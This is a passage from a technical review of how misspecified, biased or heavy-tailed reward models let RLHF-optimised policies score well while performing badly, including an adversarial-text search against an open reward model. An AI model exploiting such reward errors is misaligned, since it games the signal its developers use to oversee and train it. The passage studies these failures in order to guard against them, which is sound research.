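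However, the limit on bias doesn't shrink with more labels. With ε = 0.05, it is 0.35 for 36 features and 3.25 for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. The standard error under an optimal design is at most 2√(d/n), and ε√d exceeds that bound once n is greater than 4/ε², which is only 1,600 labels for ε = 0.05, whatever the number of features.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better without examining a huge number of answers. For some sets of 4,096 features, a method that always finds an answer within 2ε of the best must examine about 10⁵⁵ answers on average. In these sets, the answers' feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, and only one answer is good. A linear function can fit this pattern to within ε whichever answer is the good one, so labels on the other answers barely help to find it.

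*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a setting where the labels cover, to some degree, the answers that matter. It shows that least squares can multiply the error from misspecification by the density ratio between the answers the model is used on and those it was fitted to. A robust regression method avoids this amplification. The result is consistent with the lower bound because most answers in the lower bound's hard case have no labels, so the density ratio is unbounded.

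The misspecified model does much better on answers drawn from the same distribution as the labelled ones, where Lattimore and colleagues note that its mean squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d multiplying ε². Good accuracy on held-out data therefore doesn't imply a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the data distribution is fixed and covers every answer, a small enough average error guarantees a small loss. But for any fixed level of average error, some data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a policy with a large loss. Regularising the policy, as RLHF does, doesn't remove the problem.

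For example, suppose all answers are worth 0 except one, which is worth −5 and makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers. A reward model scores that answer at 5 and all the others correctly. Its average error is only 0.001, but with β = 0.5 the KL-regularised policy gives the bad answer 69% of the time.

### Biased judges and the choice of comparisons

Developers often save money by using a language model instead of people as the judge. Wang and colleagues warn that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and biases. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that choosing which comparisons to label can stop these biases from cancelling out, even if a developer first checked that they do so on a set of reference comparisons.

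Let δ(z) be the judge's preference probability for a pair minus the human one. If a developer treats the judge's labels as human, the average of δ(z)z over the labelled pairs pushes the reward estimate away from the human reward. In an example from the paper, there are three types of comparison, with feature differences of 3, 2 and −1. People have no preference in any of them, but the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If the types make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the reference data, the effects cancel:

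0.1 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.7 × 1) = 0.

If the judge labels all three types equally often, the average is 2/15. As the judge provides more labels, the fitted weight approaches about 0.115 instead of 0. Ordinary calibration, which compares the judge's probabilities with average human preferences, doesn't guarantee that the errors cancel, even on the reference data.

Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), estimates the human reward and the judge's bias together. It models the judge's preference probability as

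σ(θᵀz + aᵀW(z)),

where W(z) is a list of features describing the bias and a is a list of unknown weights. A smaller set of trusted human labels depends on θᵀz alone. The joint information matrix has a block A for the reward, a block D for the bias, and a block C for the overlap between them. The information left for the reward is

M_adj = A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

The subtracted term is large if the labels can't distinguish the reward from the bias. NAOD chooses the comparisons that minimise

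½ tr(G M_adj⁻¹),

where G measures how much an error in each direction of the reward harms the KL-regularised policy. This resembles the trace criterion of Han and colleagues, but with the adjusted matrix. Du and colleagues prove that, for large n, no estimator can have a lower worst-case loss near the true parameters than this value divided by n, and they construct one that reaches it. The result assumes that W describes the bias correctly, that the trusted labels are unbiased, and that the joint matrix has an inverse.

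In the three-type example, each type must receive at least 5% of the judge's labels, and there are as many human labels as judge labels. The shares and information values in the table follow from the paper's formulas. Loss is multiplied by n, and the simulated figures are for n = 15,360.

| Design | Shares of types 3, 2 and −1 | Information before adjustment | Information after adjustment | Predicted loss | Simulated loss |
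|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap | 90%, 5%, 5% | 2.25 | 0.44 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Equal shares | 33% each | 1.37 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| NAOD | 46%, 5%, 49% | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The first design is the worst of the three, although it seems the most informative. It mostly labels comparisons where the first answer has more of the feature, which makes it hard to distinguish a reward for the feature from a preference for whichever answer comes first. NAOD balances these with comparisons where the second answer has more of the feature.

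Du and colleagues then tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They used 17 language models as judges, with budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They measured proxy policy regret, the loss relative to a policy based on a reward fitted to separate human data.

| Selection method | Mean regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
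|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Policy-weighted, without bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29.1% lower regret than the matched design without the adjustment and 18.9% lower regret than D-optimal design. Its advantage over D-optimal design disappeared with at least 256 human labels and 1,024 judge labels.

These results are encouraging but limited. Accuracy improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody trained a language model on the rewards. The reference reward uses the same two features as the estimates, so the regret can't reflect anything those features miss. The researchers also learned the features from 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both people and judges. The stated budgets don't include these comparisons, and many developers who use a judge to save money won't have them.

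Which design is better can depend on the quality of the bias features. In the three-type simulation with 960 judge labels, Du and colleagues learned W from earlier data, with one human and one judge label per comparison. With 240 earlier comparisons, NAOD's loss was 1.59 higher than the unadjusted design's, on the scale of the first table. With 960 earlier comparisons the losses were about equal, and with 1,920 NAOD's was 0.45 lower. NAOD gives up some apparent information to separate reward from bias, which isn't worthwhile if its description of the bias is poor.

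In another simulation, the calculated uncertainty was misleading when the model left out the judge's bias. The predicted loss was 0.39, but the actual loss was 27.6. With the right bias feature, the predicted loss was 0.69 and the actual loss was 0.70. With six bias features, the loss rose to 4.0 because the features could fit any pattern in the judge's labels as bias, so only the human labels provided information about the reward.

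### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A few enormous errors in a reward model can also be dangerous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily high estimated reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are hardly better than the reference policy.

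The proof uses a policy that gives slightly more probability to answers with extreme scores than the reference policy does. For example, if the errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and are unrelated to true quality, the policy gives a total probability of 10/t to answers with errors above a threshold t, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| Threshold t | Probability of these answers | Average overestimate | KL divergence | Average density ratio |
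|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 91,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 9 million |

If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the average overestimate at the same KL divergences would be at most 0.55 and 0.07. The chi-squared penalty from the earlier section would still work here because it depends on the density ratio, which rises as the KL divergence falls. The penalty requires only that the errors have a finite mean square.

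Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which a KL penalty is enough. If the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The reason is that the exponential factor in the KL-regularised solution splits in two:

exp(r̂/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β).

With independence, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true rewards.

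Optimising against a reward model can fail even when its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. In one counterexample, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers exactly if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, and adds noise with standard deviation 2 to the rest. Almost all the highest-scoring answers then have true rewards between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, and their average true reward approaches 0.

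Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. A search for adversarial text found an answer that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But this answer was so unlikely under the chat model that a policy giving it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is evidence against catastrophic failure in these two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorem also shows that bad policies exist without showing that training finds them.

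Ordinary overoptimisation therefore probably has another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on true quality, so that answers with large positive errors also tend to be bad. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a new error if true rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

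### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to widen the confidence intervals to allow for misspecification. By the bound of Lattimore and colleagues, the width of a policy's interval becomes

b√(vᵀM⁻¹v/n) + ε(1 + √(vᵀS⁻¹v)).

In the length example, the best line is wrong by up to 1 on some pairs. With ε = 1, the added term is 1.5 for the longest answer, so the pessimistic policy stays with medium answers however many labels there are. Choosing ε is difficult, since labels from the endpoints alone would suggest that it is zero. The policy is unprotected if ε is too small, but may never leave the baseline if ε is large enough to be safe, because the added term doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. With 4,096 features, an ε of only 0.05 can add 3.25 to the width. Draper and Guttman, in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, make a similar allowance when choosing the design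 by treating the bias as random, but the designer still has to assume how large the bias is likely to be.

Developers can also reserve some labels to check the model. These should cover pairs that the design left out, since more labels on the same pairs would probably fit the model. If a near-tied pair's reward difference is wrong by 0.5, a standard test needs about 125 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an error of 0.1 takes about 3,100. A developer can't collect that many labels for every direction, which is another reason to check the optimised policy's answers against the baseline's. A failed check shows that the model is wrong, but the developer still needs new features or new labels to correct it.

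Mixing random pairs with designed ones loses less precision. If 20% of the labels go to random pairs, the designed part still provides 80% of its information, so the variance of any policy's estimated advantage rises by at most 25% and its standard error by at most 12%. The random pairs add variety that can expose a wrong model. Box and Draper similarly found that, when bias is the only concern and the shape of the function is completely unknown, measurements should be spread evenly over the region of interest. But random pairs from the reference policy seldom include the rare answers that an optimised policy may exploit. In 2,000 random pairs, an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 33% chance of appearing. Labelling only random pairs led to about 2.5 times as much regret as NAOD in the Chatbot Arena test.

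Checks and random pairs can reveal a reward model of the wrong form, but not a bias that affects every label. If the people who provide NAOD's trusted labels prefer long answers regardless of quality, the method treats that preference as part of the human reward. Finding such a bias requires labels from a different source, such as experts who have time to check each answer, which cost more than ordinary labels.
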